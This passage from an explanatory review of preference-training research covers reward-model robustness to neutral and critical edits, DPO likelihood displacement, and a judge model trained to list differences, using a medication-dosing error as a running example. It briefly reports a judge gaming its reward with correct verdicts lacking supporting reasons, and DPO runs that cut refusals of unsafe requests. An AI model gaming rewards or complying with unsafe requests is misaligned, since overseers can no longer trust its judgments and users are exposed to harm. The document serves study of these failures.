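| Ordinary | Crome | 85.5 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 |
| Pairwise | Standard | 81.2 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
| Pairwise | RRM | 82.5 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
| Pairwise | Crome | 87.8 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

The paper's abstract gives gains of up to 5.4 points on average and 13.2 on safety, but the largest gains over RRM in its main results are 5.5 points on average and 12.4 on safety. The 5.5-point gain is for a smaller base model than the one in the table.

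The largest improvement on RewardBench was in Safety, but that section, like RM-Bench's safety items, tests refusals rather than single harmful steps. On Chat Hard, which is more relevant to small errors, Crome beat RRM in three comparisons and lost in three, across three base models and both model types.

When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with the smaller Gemma 3 27B as the rewriting model, the pairwise model's average gain over RRM fell from 5.3 points to 2.6. They take the remaining gain as a sign that the method does more than pass on a strong model's knowledge. That seems fair, but about half of the gain depended on the choice of rewriting model.

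Removing the ties from Crome's training data lowered accuracy on both RewardBench and reWordBench, a test of neutral edits. Every kind of tie tested did better than none. Ties with unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench, and ties with matching content worked best on reWordBench. This fits the argument that the two kinds teach different things, although using both did not beat using unrelated questions alone on RewardBench.

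Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward models to choose the best of several drafts, and GPT-4 compared their choices. With four drafts per prompt, Crome's choice won 28.1% of the time and the standard model's won 13.9%, with the rest tied. With 32 drafts, Crome won 44.8% to 21.9%. In both cases, Crome won 67% of the comparisons that had a winner. The gap widened only because fewer comparisons ended in ties, which may be because two reward models are less likely to pick the same draft from a larger set.

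On the WildGuardTest safety test, choosing drafts with Crome led to fewer harmful answers than the other two methods, and the gap widened with more drafts. The rate of refusals on harmless prompts stayed about the same. This is a more useful safety result than the RewardBench score, because a model that simply favoured refusals would also have chosen more refusals for harmless prompts.

### Rewording that reverses a preference

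Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, show how badly reward models can handle edits that should not matter. They altered the prompts and answers in RewardBench in 28 ways, from paraphrases and typos to extra spaces around punctuation. Most of the changes apply to both answers, so the better answer should still score higher. Accuracy fell under many of the changes for each of the ten leading reward models they tested, sometimes below chance.

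RewardBench's maths pairs were flawed because the correct solution always put its final answer in a box, while the incorrect one always put it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats lowered one model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%, so some of its original accuracy came from favouring boxed answers.

Not every change in reWordBench is neutral. One type deletes a random word from the prompt and from each answer, and the researchers accept the result if its embedding has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of the original. A text that has lost its only "not" would usually pass this check. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that changes of this type may not preserve meaning perfectly, so a few of the reversals may be correct responses to a changed meaning.

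Their remedy is a regulariser, an extra term in the training loss that penalises a reward model for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently:

loss = (score − human rating)² + α × (score − paraphrase's score)²

With α set to 10, if the scores for an answer and its paraphrase differ by 0.5, the second term is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, the same penalty as missing the human rating by about 1.6 points. The first term is needed because a model could make the second term zero by giving every answer the same score. The table shows accuracy before and after the changes in reWordBench.

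| Part of RewardBench | Standard model | With the regulariser |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 54.1 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

The regulariser made every drop in accuracy smaller, although it used only paraphrases in training and the test covers many other changes. In three of the four parts of the test, the model was also more accurate on the altered text, but less accurate on the original. On safety, the fourth part, it was less accurate on both the original and the altered text, so the smaller drop was no benefit.

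Wu and colleagues suggest that safety did not improve because the training data contained no safety examples. But they also point out that the data contained no maths or code, and accuracy on altered text improved in both. Another possibility is that pushing similar texts towards the same score also shrinks some differences that matter. For example, if the paraphrasing model wrongly paraphrased "once weekly" as "regularly", the regulariser would train the reward model to ignore the schedule.

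An experiment on language models shows that this kind of training can suppress good signals along with bad ones. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) describes models that learned to give the same answer with or without a misleading hint. Before this training, the models followed both correct and wrong hints on more than half of the questions they got wrong unaided. Afterwards they followed both kinds far less often, and the drop was about the same for each. The experiment did not involve reward models, so it applies to them only by analogy.

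### An audit of 26 reward models

Accuracy ignores the size of the margin, so *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead measures confidence, defined as sigmoid(margin), before and after ten changes to items from RM-Bench. It divides the average fall in confidence by the standard deviation of the changes in confidence to get an effect size, and tests whether a fall that large could be due to chance.

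On the chat items, replacing key words with synonyms significantly reduced the confidence of 20 of the 26 models, and translating the answers did so for 22. Typos and stray web links in the prompt generally had less effect. Each model had its own pattern of weaknesses, so a fixed set of rewordings is a poor guide to a model's general stability.

Synonyms had their largest effect, 0.45, on the 8B Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, which also reached 95% Normal accuracy on RM-Bench. Success on critical edits evidently doesn't guarantee stability under neutral ones. However, the effect may be large partly because the model's confidence was very high to begin with and had more room to fall. Loose synonyms may also have made some correct answers less accurate, since correct and incorrect answers in RM-Bench's chat items can differ by a single technical term, such as "superposition".

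Zang and colleagues found that reward models were more stable in maths and code than in chat and safety, which they attribute to maths and code being objective. But many of the older models were barely better than chance on RM-Bench's code items, so some may have seemed stable because their confidence was already low.

The researchers also checked whether unstable reward models train worse language models. They used ten of the reward models, five stable and five unstable, to train language models on both clean and altered data, and had GPT-5 compare the results. The more a reward model's confidence fell, the worse the language model trained on altered data did, with a rank correlation of −0.88. Leaving out models of intermediate stability like this tends to produce a stronger correlation than a random selection would.

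### Using neutral edits to find bad training pairs

Neutral edits can also help without becoming training examples themselves. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use them to find the pairs that are most likely to teach a reward model about style. During training, their method replaces the chosen answer with versions that have the same content but different formatting, length or tone. It then checks how far the margin moves and whether the preference reverses. The more the margin moves, the less weight the original pair gets:

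weight = the larger of 0.1 and (1 − sensitivity)

Sensitivity is the average change in the margin plus a penalty for reversals. If removing the headings from a chosen answer reduces its margin from 1.2 to 0.5, the sensitivity is 0.7 and the pair's weight falls to 0.3.

With a 4-billion-parameter model, Hard accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 41.3% to 50.0% and Normal accuracy from 74.4% to 78.2%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the gains were smaller, at 4.6 points for Hard and 1.4 for Normal. The rise in Normal accuracy is the more interesting result for small errors. The reweighting in *Patterning in Practice* raised Hard accuracy by more but slightly lowered Normal accuracy.

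Accuracy depended on when the weights were calculated. Calculating them once before training and keeping them fixed reduced Hard accuracy to 38.5% and Normal accuracy to 72.1%, both lower than with standard training. An untrained reward model has not yet learned the faulty patterns that the method is meant to detect, so the early weights penalised the wrong pairs.

DynaCF builds its neutral edits with fixed rules instead of asking a language model to rewrite the answer. For maths and code, it also checks that the edits leave the numbers unchanged, and medical answers need that check at least as much.

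### When both answers are right

Labeling one answer as chosen and the other as rejected is harmful when the two are equally good. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can happen when a reward model learns from its own scores. A simple way to train a model like this is to collect several answers to each prompt, label the highest-scoring one as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, and train on the pair.

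One prompt asked for the topic of a passage about early colour film. The reward model gave "Color cinematography" 7.47 and "Color motion-picture photography" 7.72. Both are correct, but the procedure treats the first as a mistake and trains the model to widen the gap. The answers differ only in wording, so a preference for certain wording is all the model can learn from this pair. A tie label would instead train it to shrink the gap towards 0.

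False contrasts do less damage when the labels are random. If people chose between the two phrases by flipping a coin, about half of the labels would favour each phrase and the best-fitting margin would be 0. Here the labels come from the reward model's existing preference, so they favour the same phrase every time.

The evidence for harm is weak. Wang and colleagues use only this example to explain why the simple procedure did poorly, and they don't report how many of the procedure's pairs were false contrasts. The reward model's average score on six benchmarks stayed at about 76%. Its RM-Bench score rose by at least 1 point, while its score on JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons, fell by 1.5 points.

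Their alternative, SAVE, estimates each prompt's average score and compares every answer's score with it. For the colour film prompt, both answers scored above the estimate of 5.38, so SAVE counted both as good and did not contrast them. SAVE raised the average benchmark score to between 76.7% and 77.3%, depending on the language model that wrote the answers. But if a weekly and a daily methotrexate answer both scored above the estimate, SAVE would count both as good too. A method that takes its labels from the reward model's scores cannot distinguish a pair of correct answers from a pair in which one answer contains an error the reward model missed.

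The label has to come from somewhere else, and *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) bases it on which language model wrote the answer. One model is trained to give acceptable answers. At each step of its writing, the method favours likely words that lower the reward model's score, which tends to produce good answers with bad scores. A second model, trained on reversed preferences, produces bad answers with good scores. The method adds both kinds to the training data with their correct labels.

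The researchers tested this on two datasets about harmless behaviour, making new versions for only 5% of the training pairs. The retrained reward models were on average less affected by padding, repetition, capital letters and misspellings, and kept their accuracy on ordinary pairs. The new answers are written from scratch, so they do not form minimal pairs, but the same search could in principle look for single-word changes that a reward model misses.

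### Pairs for a dosing error

A training set for the methotrexate example would need more than the weekly and daily answers with one fixed label. Together, the experiments point to a mixture like this:

| Question | Answers to compare | Label | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthritis dose | "Once weekly" and "once daily" | Weekly chosen | Teach the critical edit |
| A cancer regimen with daily doses | "Once weekly" and "once daily" | Daily chosen | Prevent a general preference for "weekly" |
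| Passport renewal | "Once weekly" and "once daily" | Tie | Remove preferences that ignore the question |
| Arthritis dose | "By mouth" and "orally" | Tie | Teach the model to ignore rewording |
| Arthritis dose | Plain weekly answer and well-formatted daily answer | Weekly chosen | Stop style from outweighing the error |

The second row serves the same purpose for "weekly" as the edited film reviews did for "horror". The set would also need other drugs and other kinds of error, such as changed numbers, missing warnings and added steps, because training on one kind of edit can make a model worse at handling the others. For the same reason, a fair test would include at least one kind of edit that was not in the training data. Near-identical pairs also affect training less than ordinary pairs do, so a handful might make little difference among tens of thousands of ordinary ones.

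Mislabeled pairs are best left out, such as two correct answers labeled as chosen and rejected, or a paraphrase that changes the meaning but is labeled a tie. An automatic filter may not catch these mistakes. Crome's filter keeps pairs where a reward model disagrees with the label, so it can't distinguish a mislabeled pair from one the model got wrong.

The benchmarks in these reward model studies do not separately test wrong doses or single harmful steps. Crome's factuality rewrites may include such errors, but its main results do not show how well the trained model detects them. The nearest evidence comes from Joshi and He's classifiers. On BoolQ, training on negation edits raised accuracy on new negation edits from 62.6% to 72.9%, but lowered accuracy on edits that replaced words from 65.8% to 63.2%.

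## What happens when a language model is trained directly on near-identical pairs?

The model can learn which answer is better, but both answers can also become less likely while a third, sometimes worse than either, becomes more likely. A language model's probabilities must add up to 1, so any probability the two answers lose goes to other answers. Reward models such as Crome's avoid this problem because lowering both answers' scores by the same amount doesn't change how the two compare.

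### A loss that depends only on the gap

As with the DPO models tested on RM-Bench, an answer's score compares the trained model with the reference model it started from:

r(answer) = β × log [ P(answer | trained model) / P(answer | reference model) ]

The constant β controls how closely the model stays to the reference. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with r as the score:

loss = −log(sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))

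A language model writes one token at a time, and an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The two methotrexate answers are identical up to "once", so the probabilities of those shared words cancel out of the loss. The loss therefore depends almost entirely on the probabilities of "weekly" and "daily". The table shows two ways training could go if the model initially gives the two words equal probability, with β set to 1.

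| | "Weekly" | "Daily" | All other words | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.69 |
| Outcome A | 20% | 2% | 78% | 0.10 |
| Outcome B | 80% | 8% | 12% | 0.10 |

Both outcomes make "weekly" ten times as likely as "daily", so the loss is the same. In outcome A, though, the model is only half as likely as before to write "weekly", and other words now have 78% of the probability. Those words could include "nightly", which would be as dangerous as "daily".

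Likelihood displacement is a fall in the chosen answer's probability during preference training. According to *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), DPO tends to push the probabilities of both answers towards zero. Accuracy does not reveal this, and *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) warns that accuracy alone does not show that a model's own answers have improved.

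### How preferring "No" to "Never" can produce "Yes"

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) showed that displacement can happen with a single prompt and one-word answers. Each prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. The researchers first trained three small models to give the chosen reply, then used DPO to make each model prefer that reply to another. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen reply's probability during DPO, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

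| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen reply | Notable words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", another spelling of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "Yes", "yeah", other spellings of "no" |
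| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "no", "never", other spellings of "sure" |

(Other spellings include lower-case versions and versions with a space in front, which a language model treats as separate tokens.)

Training made words with the opposite meaning more likely when the chosen and rejected replies were close in meaning. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of its original "Yes" fell almost to zero, but the words that replaced it meant the same thing. The size of the fall therefore doesn't show how harmful it is. Razin and colleagues call this fall displacement. They consider it benign if the replies that become more likely are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. They found similar results without the initial training on the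 chosen reply, and with a different preference loss.

A small example shows how this can happen. To pick the next word, a language model takes the dot product of its internal vector with a stored vector for each word, and words with higher products are more likely. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the internal vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. With the made-up vectors below, that direction is (−1, 0.2) − (−1.1, −0.1) = (0.1, 0.3). The last two columns assume that the vocabulary has only these three words and that training takes ten steps of this size.

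| Word | Vector | Change in product per step | Probability before | Probability after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−1, 0.2) | −0.04 | 85% | 47% |
| Never | (−1.1, −0.1) | −0.14 | 10% | 2% |
| Yes | (1, 0.5) | +0.25 | 5% | 51% |

The lead of "No" over "Never" grows, as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains the most and becomes the most likely reply. The first number in each vector roughly separates yes from no. "No" and "Never" have almost the same first number, so subtracting one vector from the other removes most of the negative meaning they share. The difference happens to point towards "Yes".

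Real training also adjusts the stored word vectors, which helps raise the chosen word's probability. Razin and colleagues prove that, for a single pair of one-word answers, the chosen word could never lose probability if training adjusted only those vectors and kept the model's internal vector fixed. They tested no medical pairs, but "weekly" and "daily" also share much of their meaning, since both describe how often to do something, so the chosen word could lose probability there too.

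### The CHES score

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues propose a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. The model computes an internal vector just before each token of an answer. If S⁺ is the sum of these vectors for the chosen answer and S⁻ is the sum for the rejected one,

CHES = S⁺ · S⁻ − |S⁺|²

The first term is large when the model's internal vectors for the two answers point the same way. The second term, the baseline, is the chosen answer's product with itself. The same comparison explains the example with made-up word vectors, where "No" became less likely because its product with "Never" (1.08) was larger than its product with itself (1.04).

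A higher CHES score predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. The formula simplifies a theorem in which each product of two tokens' vectors has its own coefficient. Most of those coefficients were positive in practice, so the researchers set them all to 1.

To test the CHES score, the researchers used it to rank the pairs in two public preference datasets, then trained three models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. On UltraFeedback, the larger test reported in the main paper, the likelihood of the chosen answers always fell more, or rose less, in groups with higher scores. At the low end of the ranking, the chosen answers became more likely.

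Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, failed the same test. So did the dot product of the model's final internal vectors for the two answers, which is closely related to the cosine similarity used with text embeddings. In almost every group ranked by these measures, the chosen answers became more likely, and the few decreases were small. So a pair with few changed words does not necessarily have a high CHES score.

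This follows from the formula, which gives two identical answers a CHES score of exactly 0 but can give quite different answers a much higher score if the rejected one is longer. Suppose every vector has length 1 and any two different vectors have a dot product of 0.5. For a chosen answer of 10 tokens and a different rejected answer of 20, the score is 100 − 55 = 45. Real pairs with high scores also often had longer rejected answers. Razin and colleagues therefore filter with a length-normalised version, which averages the vectors instead of adding them. Under that version, the same pair scores 0.5 − 0.55 = −0.05, so the identical answers, still at 0, now count as more similar.

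Even the normalised score gives little information about a change to the last word. The model computes each vector before it reads the next token, so "weekly" and "daily" can affect only the vector just before the full stop. For one-word answers, the score is always 0, whether the pair is "No" and "Never" or "Yes" and "No". The outcome in those cases depends on the stored word vectors, which CHES does not include.

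### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues also found displacement in a realistic safety task. They tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests, using prompts from the SORRY-Bench test. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it was preferred. Otherwise, a reward model chose between them.

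After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. It fell by similar amounts on prompts held back for testing. The researchers had trained the models only to refuse, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the drop.

The models already refused most of the requests, so both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Training lowered the probability of one refusal relative to the other, and some of the lost probability went to answers that complied.

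Two remedies prevented the drop. One added a supervised term to the loss that directly rewards raising the probability of the chosen answer. The other kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, and it raised refusal rates more than the supervised term did. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusals fell again when the researchers kept more.

It isn't clear how much of the filter's benefit came from removing pairs because they were similar. Pairs with two refusals or two harmful answers tended to have the highest scores, so the filter also removed many pairs in which neither answer was clearly better. In a methotrexate pair, however, the two answers are similar but only one is safe. A filter that discards 95% of the data could easily discard the examples that teach the correct schedule.

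The experiment shows that displacement can be dangerous, but not that it usually is. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has often improved models' general abilities, which suggests that displacement is often benign. They also note that it is more likely to do harm in maths, where few answers are correct, so probability lost by a correct answer usually goes to a wrong one. Questions about drug doses are similar in having few correct answers.

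### Changing the loss

In 2024, Pal and colleagues had already found in controlled tests that DPO could cause displacement, lowering the chosen answer's probability, when the two answers differed by only a few edits. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that Pal's team also saw accuracy fall on such data.

The words after the edit can add to the problem. Suppose both methotrexate answers continued with "and take folic acid". DPO would make those words more likely after "weekly" and less likely after "daily". The model's internal vectors are similar in the two places, so each change partly carries over to the other answer, and the shared words can end up less likely even in the correct answer.

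The remedy that Pal and colleagues proposed, DPO-Positive, subtracts a penalty from the gap whenever the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model:

penalty = βλ × max(0, log [ P(chosen | reference model) / P(chosen | trained model) ])

The constant λ sets the size of the penalty. If the chosen answer's probability stays level or rises, the penalty is zero and the loss is the same as in DPO.

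Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, instead multiply the rejected answer's score by a number f between 0 and 1:

loss = −log(sigmoid(r(chosen) − f × r(rejected)))

This makes training push down the rejected answer's probability less strongly. The researchers found that, for 71.4% of the UltraFeedback test pairs, a training step that lowered the rejected answer's probability would also lower the chosen answer's. DPO-Shift therefore tends to keep the chosen answer more likely, but it usually leaves a smaller gap between the two. The researchers recommend keeping f close to 1 so that the gap shrinks only slightly. The gap matters for a dosing error because the model needs to write "weekly" much more often than "daily".

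Some pairs in UltraFeedback offer nothing to learn. In one example from Yang and colleagues, the chosen and rejected answers are both "Female." The two scores cancel in the DPO loss, so this pair has no effect on training. With DPO-Shift, they cancel only partly, so training on the pair makes "Female." more likely.

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, let the developer choose which way the chosen answer's probability should move. They propose two versions of the loss:

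APO-zero loss = −sigmoid(r(chosen)) + sigmoid(r(rejected))

APO-down loss = sigmoid(r(chosen)) − sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

APO-zero raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected one's. APO-down lowers both, but lowers the rejected one's more. A fall in the chosen answer's probability is not always a fault, because a developer might want it if the chosen answers are worse than what the model already writes. For example, if a model's usual answers deserve 9 out of 10, training it to imitate a chosen answer that deserves 8 would make its answers worse.

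The table shows each loss for the methotrexate outcomes from earlier, again with β set to 1. Lower values are better, but the losses have different scales, so values are comparable only within a row.

| Loss | Before training | A: both words fall | B: "weekly" rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | 0.69 | 1.44 | 0.10 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
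| APO-zero | 0 | −0.29 | −0.50 |
| APO-down | 0 | −0.58 | −0.24 |

DPO-Positive treats outcome A as worse than no training at all. DPO-Shift and APO-zero favour outcome B, while APO-down favours A.

### Evidence that small revisions help

The work on displacement suggests avoiding similar pairs, but other researchers create them on purpose. If two answers differ in length, tone and accuracy at once, any of those differences could explain the preference. Making one answer a small revision of the other reduces the number of possible explanations.

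D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested this idea with a method called CLAIR. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 32,000 prompts, and GPT-4-turbo revised each answer to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging while changing as little as possible. Each training pair used the revision as the chosen answer and the original as the rejected one. For comparison, they built another set in which Llama wrote two answers and GPT-4-turbo picked the better one.

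They then trained Llama on each set and tested it on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. The table shows the largest gain, in points, at any of 18 checkpoints on two 2024 versions of the benchmark.

| Training pairs | DPO, June | APO-zero, June | DPO, August | APO-zero, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small revisions (CLAIR) | 0.55 | 7.65 | 5.05 | 5.95 |
| Two answers by Llama | 4.00 | 4.65 | 5.20 | 5.35 |

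On the June version, the same revised pairs were almost useless with DPO and the best data of all with APO-zero, which suggests that the loss was the problem, but on the August version the two losses differed by less than a point. Choosing the best checkpoint by its benchmark score also inflates every result, though APO-zero still had the higher average over all checkpoints on both versions.

A third set of pairs, in which GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen answers from scratch, provides better evidence for small revisions. With DPO, the best checkpoint trained on this set scored 5.00 points lower than the original model in June and 3.10 lower in August. The chosen answers came from the same strong model as in CLAIR, and the loss was the same, so the advantage of the revised pairs probably came from the revision.

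But these revisions were much larger than the one-word change in the methotrexate pair. The chosen and rejected answers differed by an average of 1,108 single-character edits, while changing "weekly" to "daily" takes four. They shared only 43% of their distinct tokens, not much more than the 39% shared by two separate answers from Llama. CLAIR shows that focused revisions can be good training data, but it doesn't test one-word edits.

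*RLHF-V* (2023) uses small corrections to train models that read both images and text. People correct the faulty segments of an answer, and a modified DPO loss gives those segments more weight than the rest. The paper reports that this makes answers more trustworthy. The extra weight makes the preference more specific by marking which words were wrong.

### A closer test from 2026

Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *TD-DPO*, come closest to testing small edits and the loss together. They trained models for therapy conversations with autistic children. A therapist should not praise or accept a child's wrong answer, but language models often do. GPT-4.1 created 912 training pairs by making minimal edits to models' replies. In each pair, one reply went along with the child's mistake or evasion and the other did not.

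The researchers also built a set of pairs without the instruction to make minimal changes. All five losses they tested worked better with the minimal edits. With DPO, 86.8% of replies were acceptable, compared with 84.1% for the other set. That difference is only 5 of the 182 test items, and the differences for the other losses range from 2 to 8 items. Because all five comparisons share one test set, they are weaker evidence than five separate experiments would be.

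The same study found that DPO damaged the model's language. Repeated four-word sequences rose from 0.98% to 4.13% of its output, and replies of 30 tokens or more became almost five times as common. The model was also less likely to stop where a good reply should end. DPO had changed the probabilities of the words that the two replies in each pair shared, although those words had nothing to do with the preference.

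Lai and colleagues' own loss, TD-DPO, doubles the weight of the words in the rejected reply that differ from the chosen one and halves the weight of the words the two replies share. Repetition fell to 0.33%, and acceptable replies rose to 92.3%. Reducing the weight of the shared words to nearly zero made the results worse. The researchers suggest these words provide context that keeps training stable.

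The formula suggests another reason why TD-DPO works. In ordinary DPO, the words before the first edit cancel out because both replies give them the same probability. TD-DPO gives those words full weight in the chosen reply but only half in the rejected one, so they no longer cancel, and training makes them more likely, as a mild supervised term would. DPO-Shift has the same effect because it also reduces the weight of the rejected reply.

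*Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a simpler rule, which leaves very common tokens out of the comparison between chosen and rejected answers. These tokens account for much of the overlap between the two answers and are less closely tied to the preference than other tokens are. The rule could be risky for critical edits, because a list of common tokens might well include "not" or single digits, and the method would then ignore the tokens that separate a safe answer from a dangerous one.

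### The loss, the data and the measure of similarity

The studies disagree partly because they use different losses and different data. Changing the loss improved results on the same data, both for the revised answers in CLAIR and for the edited replies in TD-DPO. Most of the harmful pairs in the refusal experiment contained two acceptable refusals, while the revisions in the later studies were meant to correct something.

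Studies also define "similar" differently. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, call a pair difficult if its two answers received close quality ratings. They expected such answers to have similar text embeddings, but found a slight tendency in the opposite direction. A methotrexate pair would have nearly identical text, but if the rater noticed the error, the ratings would be very different and the pair would count as easy by their definition.

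Their method, MixDPO, uses DPO for the easy pairs and supervised training on the chosen answer for the hard ones. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat quality, it won 14.4% of comparisons with GPT-4-Turbo after correcting for length, compared with 9.4% for DPO. The remedies for displacement did worse than plain DPO in the same test. DPO-Positive won 4.5%, and removing the 10% of pairs with the most problematic CHES scores gave 8.1%.

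These results support the view that displacement is often harmless in general chat. The remedies may still help with safety, because AlpacaEval 2 does not measure whether a model refuses unsafe requests or gives correct doses. Pang and colleagues also ran the competing methods themselves, and the methods' inventors might have tuned them better.

The conflict over edit distance may have a similar explanation. Pal and colleagues studied it in controlled settings, while Razin and colleagues used ordinary preference data. In ordinary data, the pairs with the fewest changes can include answers with no important difference, such as the two copies of "Female." Such pairs have little or no effect on training, so they would hide any displacement caused by one-word corrections.

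Researchers still treated displacement as an open problem in 2026. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls it a critical issue, and *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) proposes another loss that weakens the effect of the rejected answer. None of these studies varies the size of an edit separately from its importance. To separate the two effects, researchers could train models with several losses on critical and neutral edits, each in one-word and whole-sentence versions, and record the probabilities of the chosen answer, the rejected answer and plausible alternatives such as "once nightly".

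A developer who trains on methotrexate pairs can already run a smaller version of this check. Besides confirming that "weekly" is more likely than "daily", the developer should make sure that the weekly answer has not become less likely during training, and read a sample of new answers to see what the model now writes in place of "daily".

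## Does it help to make the judge list the differences first?

Listing the differences first probably helps a judge find a changed word and ignore style, but the list doesn't show which version is correct. An ordinary reward model scores the weekly methotrexate answer without reading the daily one, so it can't identify the single word on which the comparison depends. A judge that reads both answers can find that word first and then assess whether it matters.

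### RightDiff's four stages

RightDiff, the generative reward model that Chen and colleagues published in November 2026, works this way. It reads a prompt and two answers, then writes an evaluation in four stages:

1. It lists up to six differences, quotes both answers for each, and marks each difference material or immaterial. A material difference changes how useful the answer is, for example by changing a conclusion or creating a safety problem. Length and formatting are normally immaterial unless the prompt asks for them.
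2. It turns the material differences into two to five criteria that a reader could check.
3. It compares the answers on each criterion and names a winner or a tie.
4. It weighs those verdicts and picks one answer. An overall tie is not allowed.

A much larger model wrote the training examples one stage at a time. When it wrote the criteria, it had the prompt and the list of differences but not the answers. A model that sees both answers can pick one first and then write criteria to justify the choice, such as rewarding thoroughness because it has already picked the longer answer. Without the answers, it has to base the criteria on the listed differences.

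The trained judge has no such barrier, because it writes all four stages in one pass with both answers in its context. The barrier is also weak for a minimal pair, because the list of differences quotes the only words that differ.

### A reward for the right verdict and the right reasons

Chen and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, with a reward that multiplies two numbers:

reward = verdict × (total match score / number of reference points)

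The verdict is 1 if the judge picked the better answer and 0 otherwise. The reference points are the material differences and criteria from the larger model's evaluation, and another model gives each one a score from 0 to 1 for how well the judge's claims match it. If there are four reference points and the judge matches three of them with scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.2, the total is 2 out of a possible 4, so the judge gets 0.5 if its verdict is correct and 0 otherwise.

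Two rules make this harder to exploit. Each claim can match only one reference point, so a vague remark can't count several times. Claims beyond the number of reference points are ignored, which removes the benefit of listing everything. The table shows the effect of changing the reward for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Correct verdict without matching evidence | Average differences listed |
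|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5% | 3.2 |
| Verdict only | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6% | 2.5 |
| Verdict and evidence added, not multiplied | 85.1 | 74.0 | 10.2% | 3.8 |
| No limit on claims | 85.8 | 75.2 | 6.8% | 8.1 |
| One claim can match several points | 85.5 | 74.5 | 9.4% | 3.5 |
| Full reward | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1% | 3.3 |

Rewarding only the verdict raised accuracy on the easier benchmark, lowered it on RM-Bench, and nearly doubled the share of correct verdicts with unsupported reasons. This is good evidence for rewarding more than the verdict. But the judge lists the differences in every row of the table, so the table can't show how much the list itself contributes.

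Prompting alone did worse than full training on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with written reasons. A judge that was only told to use the same format chose correctly 68.2% of the time and recovered 42.1% of the main human reasons, while the fully trained model chose correctly 77.7% of the time and recovered 79.6% of the reasons.

### Is it the best reward model?

The 8B model averaged 76.1% on RM-Bench, with 73.1% in chat, 75.9% in maths, 63.2% in code and 92.4% in safety. Chen and colleagues say it outperforms all open reward models and the leading proprietary judges. The proprietary judges in their table are mid-2024 versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones.

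The claim about open models is wrong because it ignores Skywork-Reward-V2. The Skywork version that uses the same base model as RightDiff, Qwen3-8B, scores each answer alone and reached 82.6% on RM-Bench. Liu and colleagues also reported 93.7% for it on RewardBench, compared with RightDiff's 86.1%. Their experimental Llama version, which also learned from discarded pairs with the labels reversed, reached 96.0% on RM-Bench. Some larger generative models also did better than RightDiff, including a 32-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 at 83.9%. BR-RM's 76.4% in chat is higher than RightDiff's score there, although chat is RightDiff's strongest claim.

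The gap shows that a model can do very well on these tests without listing any differences. But Skywork's models were trained on 26 million pairs and RightDiff on about 55,000, so the gap doesn't prove that scoring answers separately is the better method.

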